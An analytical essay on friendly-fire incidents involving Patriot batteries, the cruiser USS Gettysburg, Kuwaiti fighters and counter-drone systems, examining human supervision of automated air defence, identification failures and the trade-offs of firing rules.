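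Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory how to make crews vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

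His team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Vane had asked how the air defence branch had reached a point where the shootings were "almost inevitable", so the study set out to explain a failure rather than to test whether better crews would have avoided it. The team had no comparison group. Up to 40 American Patriot batteries took part in the war, with crews who had come through the same training system, and most of the batteries shot down no friendly aircraft. Poor training can explain why a crew accepted a false classification, but not why the classification appeared on that crew's screen and not another's.

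Hawley's 1992 paper is stronger evidence than most explanations written afterwards, because he wrote it 11 years before the shootdowns. A senior warrant officer who had worked on the Army's inquiry told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. But having made the prediction gives Hawley a stake in the conclusion, and he predicted a kind of accident but did not estimate how many there would be.

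The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about a month after Hawley's team briefed Vane. It recommended giving operators more control and training crews on confusing scenarios with events they had not been told to expect. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both groups drew on the same inquiries. The Board had heard from Army and Air Force investigators, and it warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

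### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

Hawley reports that the two shootings made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriots. Vane reasonably called this unacceptable, but the figure is a poor estimate of how often Patriot makes mistakes.

With only 11 engagements, the error rate is very uncertain. If each engagement had the same independent risk of being a mistake, the 95% confidence interval for that risk would be about 2% to 52%. The rate also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires, as in the earlier base-rate calculation. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at places the Patriots were defending, and the batteries had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, killing the same three people, the rate would have been about 2%.

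The 18% figure also cannot show whether automation made matters worse overall. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. No ballistic missile damaged anything or killed anyone in the coalition's forces, and the Board called the missile defence a substantial success. The same largely automatic procedure was used in those engagements and in the two shootings.

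To find out whether a more manual procedure would have been safer, investigators would need to know how many of the nine missiles would have got through if people had made each decision. They would also need to know how many friendly aircraft a frightened or tired operator would have shot at when the computer correctly did not. An accident inquiry cannot determine either number, because both concern events that did not happen. Replaying the recorded radar tracks to fresh crews, with and without the automatic mode, could at least give an estimate.

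### What changed after 2003

The Army responded by adding further oversight of firing decisions, including incidents like those in Iraq in its training, and teaching operators how to query the system about its classifications. In Hawley's view, the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

Hawley was still not satisfied by 2017. Training had not become much longer, and the Army continued to move people out of crew jobs before they became experts. Similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. These incidents are better evidence that the problem had persisted than the two shootings alone, although Hawley does not say how many there were.

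He sharply criticises the official requirement for "positive human control", which he says nobody ever clearly defined. In practice, it could mean little more than having "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is effectively fully automated. This is a stricter test than the Pentagon's categories, which classify a weapon by what its operator is able to do, regardless of how well the operator does it.

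Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot. He considers both too little and too much trust in the system to be failures, and recommends that crews learn from experience when to trust it and when to check it. This requires long, expensive practice on difficult cases and commanders who accept that a cautious crew will sometimes be slow.

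### The Navy's Aegis ships

Hawley compares Patriot units unfavourably with high-reliability organisations, which keep accident rates low in complex and unpredictable work. His examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Two of these are naval, so the Navy's air defences seem a natural place to look for better practice.

Aegis, the automated command and weapons system on American cruisers and destroyers, combines information from radar and other sources and directs the ship's missiles. In principle, more people are involved in a firing decision on an Aegis ship than in a Patriot battery. Sailors in the combat information centre follow the air picture, the captain is there to decide, and commanders elsewhere in the group can overrule him. The Navy also expects "forceful backup", which means that anyone who sees a mistake coming should speak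 up or step in. A lone Patriot battery with a weak link to its headquarters had far fewer of these checks.

Involving more people does not guarantee a correct identification. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired on two American fighters returning to their carrier.

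### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

*Gettysburg* was the air defence commander for the group around the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces in the Red Sea, but it had little recent practice working with that group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the group. It had rejoined the group just days before the shooting and took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that preceded the accident.

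The equipment was also in poor condition. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that it was down on the evening of the shooting from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Zulu (Greenwich) time. IFF had several intermittent faults, and the ship sometimes displayed out-of-date replies or failed to match a reply to the right track. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning.

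The Houthis responded to the American strikes with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected. The Navy reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain enough that he called his superiors with his concerns. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. People aboard the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar too.

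Two F/A-18 Super Hornets still in the air appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship's crew then took them for anti-ship missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., *Gettysburg* fired one missile at each. The crew of the leading jet watched the missile rise and at first thought it was meant for a drone. It then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second crew lit their afterburners and kept their hands near the ejection handle as the other missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

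After someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. Both missiles had launched within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet. The delay mattered more for any aircraft still approaching.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Super Hornets, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
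| Reported as | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missiles |
| How the weapon came to fire | Largely automatic procedure, under self-defence rules | Order to ready launchers released an automatic shot | Captain decided to engage |
| Identification | Military IFF unreliable throughout the campaign | Same, but the false track could not have replied | IFF faulty, and the watch did not know |
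| Picture from other units | Data links weak or missing | Data links weak or missing | Data network down for three hours that evening |
| Killed | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The clearest difference between the *Gettysburg* case and the Patriot shootings is that the cruiser's captain made the decision to fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigation's finding that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", but they failed to give the forceful backup for which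 they had trained. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the ship from firing at the second jet.

Although humans made the decision, they still depended on machines. The investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, much as Hawley had criticised the Patriot crews. An illustrative calculation shows why the undetected IFF fault was so harmful. Suppose that hostile craft never reply and that friendly ones fail to reply 2% of the time. Silence then multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 50. If a fault in the ship's own equipment loses half of all friendly replies, silence only about doubles those odds. A crew who don't know about the fault can't discount the silence and will go on treating it as strong evidence.

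The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes, all concerning people: too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. It omits the software problem affecting IFF. According to TWZ, a naval officer told reporters that this problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet's Aegis ships. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting on correcting faults in Aegis. Anyone who read only the summary might conclude that better training would have been enough.

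The unredacted parts of the full investigation are more balanced. They describe the captain as constrained by earlier decisions, some outside his control, but conclude that he was wrong to shoot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the group, Air Force Times reports. The captain lost his command in January 2025. The Navy says it also held others accountable, but it withheld their names, any punishments and many of the investigation's conclusions.

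Hawley's complaint about hindsight also applies here. Investigators with months to assemble the evidence can see that the information pointed to friendly aircraft, but the people on watch had it scattered across different screens and radio circuits. The complaint is weaker in this case, though, because *Gettysburg*'s captain knew what he was ordering and had a room full of people to ask, whereas the Patriot tactical director did not realise that his order would fire a missile.

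One naval shooting and two by Patriots cannot establish which service is safer. They are enough to reject the simple explanation that the Army's Patriots shot down aircraft because the Army handed decisions to a computer, and that the Navy's practice of keeping a captain in charge would have prevented it. The Navy's method depends on people who know one another's habits and know which of their instruments to doubt. *Gettysburg*'s crew had spent too little time with the group to learn its habits, and no one had told the watch which instruments to doubt.

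### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Many people took this to mean that missiles fired from the ground had hit them.

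The Wall Street Journal then reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the three jets, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*. The Journal relied on three people who knew the investigation's first findings, and Reuters could not independently confirm the account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Central Command declined to comment on whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved because the investigation was still open. Its original statement is consistent with the report, since a country's air defences can include its fighters.

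The newspaper's version has some further support. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that specialists who examined images of the incident concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the F-15Es. Writing in late September, Valduga also says that public information had still not fully explained why the Kuwaitis misidentified the jets. The pilot's involvement therefore looks probable, but far less is known about the chain of causes than in the Patriot and *Gettysburg* cases.

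(One of the American pilots was unlucky twice. About a month later, a surface-to-air missile brought down his next aircraft over Iran, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.)

Kuwaiti forces were already tense because an Iranian drone had recently got through the country's defences and killed six American soldiers at a port. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* reports, citing a newspaper's sources, that someone declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on Kuwaiti radar. A former US Air Force pilot still found the incident "perplexing", because allied pilots train in procedures meant to prevent such incidents.

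If the newspaper's account is right, a pilot launched a separate missile at each of three friendly jets, so direct human control did not prevent the error. All three shots may have come from one misjudgement, because once he believed the group was hostile, that belief would have justified each shot. Automated batteries can repeat an error in the same way when several receive the same faulty track.

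Valduga counts four F-15Es lost in the whole campaign, so friendly fire caused three of the four losses. This 75% has the same weakness as the Patriots' 18%, and it cannot show that human pilots are worse at identification than automatic batteries. That comparison would require knowing how many friendly aircraft Kuwaiti pilots and batteries encountered and correctly let pass.

The pilot may also have had less control than his position in the cockpit suggests. If controllers on the ground told him that the jets were hostile, he chose when to fire but relied on them to identify the target, as *Gettysburg*'s captain relied on his ship's display. To determine how much he decided himself, investigators would have to establish who declared the F-15Es hostile, whether anyone checked their transponders, and whether the pilot was close enough to see what he was shooting at.

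## Friendly drones shot down, lost or misidentified

Air defence crews also shoot at their own side's drones. A drone has no crew aboard to see a missile coming or radio for the shooting to stop. Because no crew member dies, these mistakes are investigated less than the loss of a jet, and much of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters within days of the incident.

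Each case began with a different failure. Near Fort Hancock in Texas, one agency did not tell another that it was flying. In the Red Sea, a warship's crew could not work out whose drone it was. In Ukraine, an operator lost control of a drone, which then flew back towards its own side.

### A laser at Fort Hancock

In late February 2026, American soldiers near Fort Hancock, a town on the Mexican border, used a laser to shoot down a drone they took for a threat. It belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The weapon was the Army's version of AeroVironment's LOCUST laser, which tracks a small aircraft and holds a concentrated beam on its components.

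CBP launched the drone without notifying the military task force on the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). DroneXL (2026), a trade site, cites a New York Times report in which a Pentagon official said that a preliminary internal report had confirmed this. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the military also did not coordinate its use of the laser with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civil airspace, and told the FAA only after the shot. These details come mostly from unnamed officials. The Pentagon fired the shot, so it has an interest in showing that CBP was at fault.

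The three agencies' much vaguer joint statement described military action against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and with no commercial aircraft nearby. Slayton (2026) points out in *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* that the statement did not identify the drone's owner or what destroyed it.

Reports disagree on the date of the shot. CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* puts it on Wednesday 25 February, while Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) puts it on Thursday. Wednesday is more likely, because Insurance Journal's sources say the FAA heard about it that day. The public learned of it on Thursday evening, when the FAA enlarged an existing flight restriction around the town. Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone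 Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* reports that air ambulances and rescue flights had to coordinate with air traffic controllers in Albuquerque before entering. The restriction was to last until 24 June and did not affect commercial flights.

The two missing messages put different aircraft at risk. CBP could probably have saved the drone by notifying the soldiers. By notifying the FAA, the soldiers would have helped keep airliners away from the beam. That would have saved the drone only if the FAA knew about the flight, and DroneXL says that CBP had filed no flight notice. Enlarging the restricted area afterwards also protected only other aircraft, because the drone was already in airspace that the military considered its own, where soldiers had more reason than usual to suspect anything they had not heard about.

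Better judgment by the soldiers might not have helped much. Military officials say that more than 1,000 drones a month cross the southern border without permission. Suppose a laser crew sees 100 smugglers' drones for every unannounced government drone. If the crew treats every unannounced drone as hostile, it will be right 99% of the time, but it will also shoot down every unannounced government drone within range. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the opposite problem, because enemy missiles were so rare that an alarm was weak evidence of a real attack. At the border, an unexplained drone probably is hostile, so crews need specific information about which drones are friendly.

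### Party balloons near El Paso

About two weeks earlier, CBP personnel had fired a laser on loan from the Pentagon at what they thought was a smugglers' drone near Fort Bliss, an Army base next to El Paso's airport. DefenseScoop says the target was Mylar party balloons. DroneXL, again citing The New York Times, reports four balloons, Slayton mentions one, and the Los Angeles Times says the laser hit nothing.

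Late on 10 February the FAA ordered the airspace within 10 nautical miles of El Paso's navigation beacon, from the ground up to 18,000 feet, closed for 10 days, but reopened it about eight hours later. DroneXL counts 14 cancelled flights and says medical evacuation flights had to divert to a place 45 miles away. The FAA had not warned the White House, the Pentagon or the local authorities, so it was partly responsible for the failure to communicate.

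The administration first attributed the closure to a drone incursion by Mexican cartels. Later reports pointed to a dispute over the laser. Muntean, Skores and Dautrich report in *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* that the Defense Department wanted to use the laser before it and the FAA had met to review the possible effects on aircraft. House Transportation Committee Democrats complained to the three departments about the conflicting explanations.

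DroneXL calls the balloon incident a sensor calibration failure and the Fort Hancock incident a process failure. The sensor explanation is a guess, because the operators may have misread accurate data. The distinction is still useful, because a shared list of flights could have saved CBP's drone but would not have included a party balloon. To identify the balloon, the operators needed a camera or another way to examine it, and enough time to do so.

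### Coordination without approval

Senators questioned Mark Ditlevson, the Pentagon's nominee to run homeland defence, about El Paso on 26 February, the day the news from Fort Hancock came out. Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026) reports that he argued the law on counter-drone operations requires the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA but not to obtain its approval. He said that the Pentagon and the FAA had exchanged technical data for over 14 months and that the Pentagon had notified the FAA before the firing. Senator Tim Kaine replied that this notice had reportedly come only minutes beforehand, and Senator Jack Reed said the coordination had failed.

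Ditlevson may have been right about approval, but the same statute also requires a "risk-based assessment" of the effect on airspace before the military uses this authority, as the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) noted in a letter of 13 March. According to the letter, the FAA said it had closed El Paso's airspace because the Pentagon had not supplied the data for such an assessment, and the FAA's administrator told a closed briefing that the operation "was not well coordinated". Another letter, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, called the government's coordination process for counter-drone work "clearly broken".

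Most of this argument concerned airliners. Scientists could have spent 14 months establishing whether a laser would harm a passenger jet without anyone setting up a way for CBP to tell a laser crew about a launch. Notifying the crew is technically much easier, but it has to be done for every flight.

Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the Defense, Transportation and Homeland Security departments to investigate both incidents jointly. She wanted them to examine, among other things, the decisions to fire, compliance with the law, the risks to civil aircraft and any policy changes needed. None of the three appears to have announced such an inquiry. She also wrote that the administration had declared the incidents classified. The public therefore has no official account of why the soldiers thought CBP's drone was threatening, whether they tried to contact other agencies, or who authorised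 the shot. Those details would show how much of the judgment came from a person rather than the tracking equipment.

### From the March tests to August

The government tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. DefenseScoop reports that testers fired it at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 for several seconds at its maximum effective range, and defence officials said it did no damage that would endanger an airliner. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the laser would not fire when it detected a commercial aircraft's signals. At one point the laser shut itself off, and the testers eventually found that it had detected an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles from the range.

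That unplanned shutdown is decent evidence that the safeguard works, because nobody had arranged for the airliner to be part of the test. The safeguard lets the machine veto a person's decision to fire, which reverses the arrangement in most supervised weapons. "You almost have to force it to fire," Colonel Scott McLellan, an officer in the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told DefenseScoop.

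On 10 April the two agencies announced a safety agreement. The FAA (2026) said that proper controls were in place and that the laser did not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft. The agreement lets the military use counter-drone equipment without new approval each time, provided it meets set conditions, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). This should reduce the need for emergency closures. The agencies did not release the agreement's text.

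On 25 and 26 August the military used the laser against three drones in the Rio Grande Valley, hundreds of miles from Fort Hancock. *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (Corpi, 2026) reports that officials did not at first say whether the drones were over American or Mexican territory. By early September the count had reached 11. *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (CBS News, 2026) reports that officials said they now coordinated regularly with the FAA. The article describes the August shots as the system's debut, which leaves out the CBP drone.

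AVweb's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* reports that the number of drones probing the valley fell by roughly 75%, though officials acknowledged that operators may have moved to other routes. The fall is also little evidence of how often the laser hits the wrong drone. Even if all 11 targets were smugglers' drones, the true share of shots that hit the wrong drone could be as high as 24%, at the 95% confidence level.

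By August the protection for airliners had improved considerably, but there is much less evidence of improvement for the kind of aircraft the soldiers had shot down. McLellan said that the March tests included friendly aircraft and that the system stopped the operator from firing in several scenarios. However, an automatic block on firing that depends on an aircraft's signals cannot protect a small drone that sends none. The FAA's announcement covers passenger aircraft, pilots, navigation equipment and air traffic services, and does not mention other agencies' drones. The unpublished agreement may deal with them, and CBP may now routinely announce its launches, though in February the agencies promised only "increased cooperation and communication".

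### A frigate and a silent Reaper

On 27 February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen*, newly arrived in the Red Sea, fired two SM-2 interceptors at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance and attack drone. Both missed, and the Reaper continued its mission. Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, cites a German military news site's report that the drone's transponder was off, so coalition forces could not use it to identify the drone as friendly.

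The frigate had asked nearby allies about the drone before it fired. Sprenger does not give their answer, but they presumably did not recognise the drone. *Hessen* belonged to a European Union mission. The United States led a separate operation in the same waters, and the Reaper's crew may have reported to neither operation. A US official said American commanders and the EU were investigating how to keep friendly aircraft safely apart.

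*Hessen*'s check could easily have misled its crew, much as the undetected IFF fault later misled *Gettysburg*'s. The allies' failure to recognise a drone is strong evidence that it is hostile only if they know about nearly all the friendly drones in the area. Their answer would sound the same if they knew about only half, and a newly arrived crew has little basis for judging how many they know about.

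The lack of a transponder signal may have been deliberate. Crews sometimes have good reason to switch a transponder off, because an enemy can detect its transmissions. They then depend on every friendly force with a missile in range knowing the drone is there. In this case a person appears to have made a real effort to identify the target, and according to the public account, the Reaper survived only because two missiles missed.

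Boris Pistorius, then Germany's defence minister, confirmed the same day that *Hessen* had shot down two hostile drones and had twice failed to hit another aircraft. A more cautious crew might not have fired the two missiles at the Reaper, but might also have taken longer to engage the hostile drones.

### A Switchblade that circled back

In Ukraine, a crew flying interceptor drones destroyed a Ukrainian Switchblade 600 that they mistook for a Russian V2U attack drone. The Ukrainian news outlet Новини Донбасу reported the incident, citing Serhii Beskrestnov, a communications and electronic-warfare specialist who published a video of the interception.

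Beskrestnov first said the mistake happened because different drones look very similar and pilots have only seconds to identify them while their commanders demand immediate results. In a later correction, he said the Switchblade had set off towards an important target, but Ukrainian jamming cut its control link. It flew to a reserve point and began circling near Ukrainian positions. A monitoring system then marked it as hostile, and the interceptors attacked it.

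If the first account were right, a longer look or a distinctive marking on the Switchblade might have prevented the mistake. These measures may have helped less under the corrected account, because a person or software (the report does not make clear which) had already labelled the drone hostile before the interceptor pilots saw it. The pilots would have been looking for confirmation in a small, moving camera picture, in much the same position as a Patriot crew looking at a track that has already been classified.

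Each unit may have done its job properly. The jammers jammed signals, the Switchblade followed a lost-link routine, and the interceptors attacked a drone that their own side's system had marked as an enemy. To prevent the loss, someone would have had to tell the jamming unit about the Switchblade's route, or tell the air defenders where it would go if it lost contact.

Beskrestnov is the only source for all of this, and he revised his first version, so the exact sequence may still be wrong. He says that such mistakes have destroyed drones worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and will become more common without reliable identification equipment. His warning is plausible because there are more drones of more types in the air, but he does not give a count.

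### Tower 22 and the drone nobody assessed

Crews can also make the opposite mistake and fail to act against an enemy drone. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people.

The next day, two US officials gave their preliminary view that the base had mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning at the same time (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). This explanation spread widely. About a week later, the military's initial assessment was that American forces had probably not detected the drone at all, perhaps because it was flying so low, according to a Washington Post story that UAS Vision reposted.

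The Army's full investigation does not entirely support either version. Stars and Stripes (2025) carries a Washington Post account based on the investigation report. The Army withheld over half of the report's more than 4,500 pages. At 5:30 a.m. the watch team were following an American drone as it finished a surveillance flight. A minute later, the radar display signalled an unknown object approaching from the south. The team kept their attention and their powerful surveillance camera on the friendly drone as it landed. Nobody assessed the unknown object as a threat or ordered people to take cover, and it struck four minutes later.

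The friendly drone therefore mattered mainly as a distraction. According to the investigators, the crew did not properly examine the attacking drone, rather than examining it and mistaking it for the friendly one. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because troops on watch said they had not seen the attacker on their screens but described two objects they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter. One of those objects may have been the attacker, in which case someone misidentified it very quickly.

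The investigators found several reasons for the lack of attention. The radars did not classify objects as drones. The night crew worked 12-hour shifts and suffered from "cumulative exhaustion". An enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer, and the crew did not feel able to make important decisions. About 90 minutes before the strike, an intelligence report had warned that militias were discussing an attack, and the second-in-command had told the team to stay vigilant. This instruction did not ensure that the team paid attention, as in the experiments on keeping watch.

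Four months earlier, senior commanders had refused a request for a system that could shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. They had also refused a better radar. Tower 22 had only electronic equipment for disabling drones or disrupting their course. Even if the team had correctly identified the drone, it might not have been able to stop it, but people would have had up to four minutes to reach the bunkers.

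Afterwards, the Army cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training. Four officers faced disciplinary action, but the Army did not publish their names or punishments.

### "Undetected" in Kuwait

The Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait in 2026 seems to have got through for a different reason. The Army calls the drone "undetected" and says it made every effort to prevent casualties, according to ABC News' *'Every effort' was made to prevent casualties from 'undetected' Iranian drone strike* (2026). CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* (2026) describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages that defends the Army's handling of the attack, which bereaved families had criticised.

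If no sensor detected the drone, there was no track to misidentify, and neither a looser firing rule nor a more alert operator would have helped. The remedy would have to be better radar, more sensors, or stronger shelters. The word "undetected" still calls for some caution, because the military's first assessment of Tower 22 also concluded that the drone there had probably escaped detection, and investigators later found that a radar had shown it. The Kuwait finding is stronger than that early assessment because it comes from a completed investigation, but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to check whether the sensors failed to detect the drone or the operators missed it.

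### Why stricter firing rules trade one error for another

After a crew shoot down a friendly drone, commanders want more checks before the next shot. Suppose a crew have two ways of checking a drone, perhaps a camera and a call to other units. Each check is right 90% of the time, for both friendly and hostile drones, and their errors are independent. The commander can let the crew fire if either check indicates a hostile drone, or only if both do.

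| Firing rule | Friendly drones fired on, per 100 | Hostile drones let through, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Either check indicates hostile | 19 | 1 |
| One check only | 10 | 10 |
| Both checks indicate hostile | 1 | 19 |

Moving from the loosest rule to the strictest saves 18 friendly drones but lets through 18 more hostile ones. If each check were right 95% of the time, the strict rule would hit about 0.3 friendly drones and let through about 10 hostile ones per 100 of each, cutting both errors by nearly half or more. A commander can trade one error for the other by changing the rule, but needs better information to reduce both.

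The table doesn't account for the time the second check takes. In the earlier illustrative case, a crew had 46 seconds to decide about an incoming drone. If the check takes 30 seconds, 16 are left. If it takes a minute, the strict rule effectively prevents the crew from firing. The Air Force's approval rule for the Patriots in 2003 had much the same effect.

How strict a rule should be depends on the harm that each mistake does. Let p be the probability that a drone is hostile, H the harm if a hostile drone gets through, and F the harm of shooting down a friendly one. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means:

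p > F / (F + H)

If letting an attack through is 19 times as bad as losing a friendly drone, the crew should fire at anything with more than a 5% chance of being hostile. At that threshold, they may destroy many friendly drones even if each decision to fire is sound. Losing a friendly jet with two people aboard is far worse, so the threshold for firing at a possible jet should be much higher. This is a reason to expect even careful crews to shoot down more friendly drones than friendly crewed aircraft. It also means a crew cannot safely apply the drone threshold to a track that might be a jet.

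The same formula gives a much lower threshold for ordering people to take cover, because a false alarm only deprives them of some sleep. If a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the order makes sense at a probability of 0.1%. At Tower 22, the watch team did not have to be confident that the object was hostile, or even that it was a drone, before waking the base. The threshold can be set too low, since people who have run to the bunkers every night for a month may stop hurrying. But a unit can set separate thresholds for taking cover and for firing, so that the order to take cover doesn't have to wait for a decision to fire.

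Jamming can cause the loss of a friendly drone, as it did with the Switchblade, although it seems a similarly cautious step because it may only send the aircraft home. AVweb reports that troops on the Mexican border used jamming in that way before they had lasers. A mistake with a laser is harder to correct. Colonel Robert Felicio, whose unit uses the laser, sees its advantage in ensuring that a drone "can't be used again against you", but the same effect meant that CBP could not use its own drone again.

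Commanders are also under pressure to loosen the rules after an attack gets through. Kuwaiti forces were already tense after the strike that killed the six soldiers when they mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. A force that changes its rules after every failure could alternate between letting attacks through and shooting down friendly aircraft.

### Transponders, flight plans, shared displays and corridors

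Small transponders that identify a drone as friendly are the obvious remedy. According to The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology*, larger drones in the United States must already carry a transponder that identifies the owner and broadcasts the drone's position. An open broadcast suits a delivery drone much better than a military one, because the enemy can receive it too. Coded military IFF is harder to imitate, but the transponder adds weight, cost and power consumption to every drone, including one-way attack drones that are meant to be expendable. Forces also have to replace the codes if an enemy captures a drone that carries them.

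A partly successful transponder programme also increases the danger to friendly drones that do not reply. Suppose a crew see equal numbers of friendly and hostile drones, and hostile ones never reply. If no friendly drone has a transponder, a silent drone is as likely to be friendly as hostile. If 90% of friendly drones reply correctly, 91% of silent drones are hostile, and if 98% reply, 98% are. The crew then have a stronger reason to shoot at any silent drone. The programme would still save drones overall, because far fewer friendly ones would be silent, but a broken transponder, or a Reaper crew's decision to switch theirs off, would be more dangerous than before.

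Sharing flight plans would have been the simplest remedy at Fort Hancock, where a message to the laser crew would probably have sufficed. Shared plans require no equipment on the drone and no radio signal during the flight that could reveal it. But people have to send them for every flight, and they have to reach the crew with the weapon as well as its headquarters. If friendly units launch 50 drones a day in one area and 99% of the notices arrive, the crew will still meet an unannounced friendly drone every two days on average. Plans also become outdated if something goes wrong in flight. The Switchblade's planned route led to a Russian target, so a useful notice would also have had to include its reserve point.

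A common air picture is a display that combines tracks and identifications from several units. It could have shown *Hessen*'s crew where the Reaper was without anyone having to ask, provided the Reaper's operators were willing to share its position with another mission. It also updates when a drone changes course, which a written flight plan does not. But these displays can fail, as USS *Gettysburg*'s data network did, and a small, low-flying drone may not appear on any radar that feeds them.

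A shared display also spreads mistakes. In Beskrestnov's corrected account, the wrong label on the Switchblade came from a monitoring system, and a crew elsewhere acted on it. Designers could reduce this risk by showing who labelled each track, when, and on what evidence. A crew would then know whether anyone had looked at the drone, although reading that information would take some of the seconds they have to decide.

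Safe corridors, which the Defense Science Board recommended after the Patriot shootings, need less communication during the flight. They work poorly for a small drone that has lost satellite navigation, and hardly at all for a loitering munition that must search wherever its target might be. A drone that strays out of its corridor may be in more danger than if no corridor existed, because defenders expect friendly aircraft to be inside it.

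Predictable routes also help an enemy who is watching. The militants who attacked Tower 22 may have known that a landing drone would occupy the watch team and timed their own drone to arrive with it, although the investigators could not establish this. Changing the corridors and landing times often would make such timing harder, but every crew with a weapon would then have to receive each change before the next drone returned.

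## Autonomy observed in Ukraine and other wars

Most small attack drones rely on satellite navigation and on a radio link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera's picture back. Russia and Ukraine jam both, and sometimes they jam their own drones, as Ukraine did with the Switchblade that circled back. Engineers have responded by moving tasks from the pilot to a computer on the drone, starting with those that are easiest to automate. Each task they move leaves the pilot with less to decide or less chance to change a decision.

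### What moves aboard the drone

Flying the aircraft was the first task to be automated. An autopilot reads motion sensors many times a second and corrects the motors, so the drone stays level even when the pilot's commands stop arriving. It can also follow a planned route if it can determine its position. This is harder without satellite navigation, because a drone that estimates its position only by adding up its own movements becomes less accurate the longer it flies.

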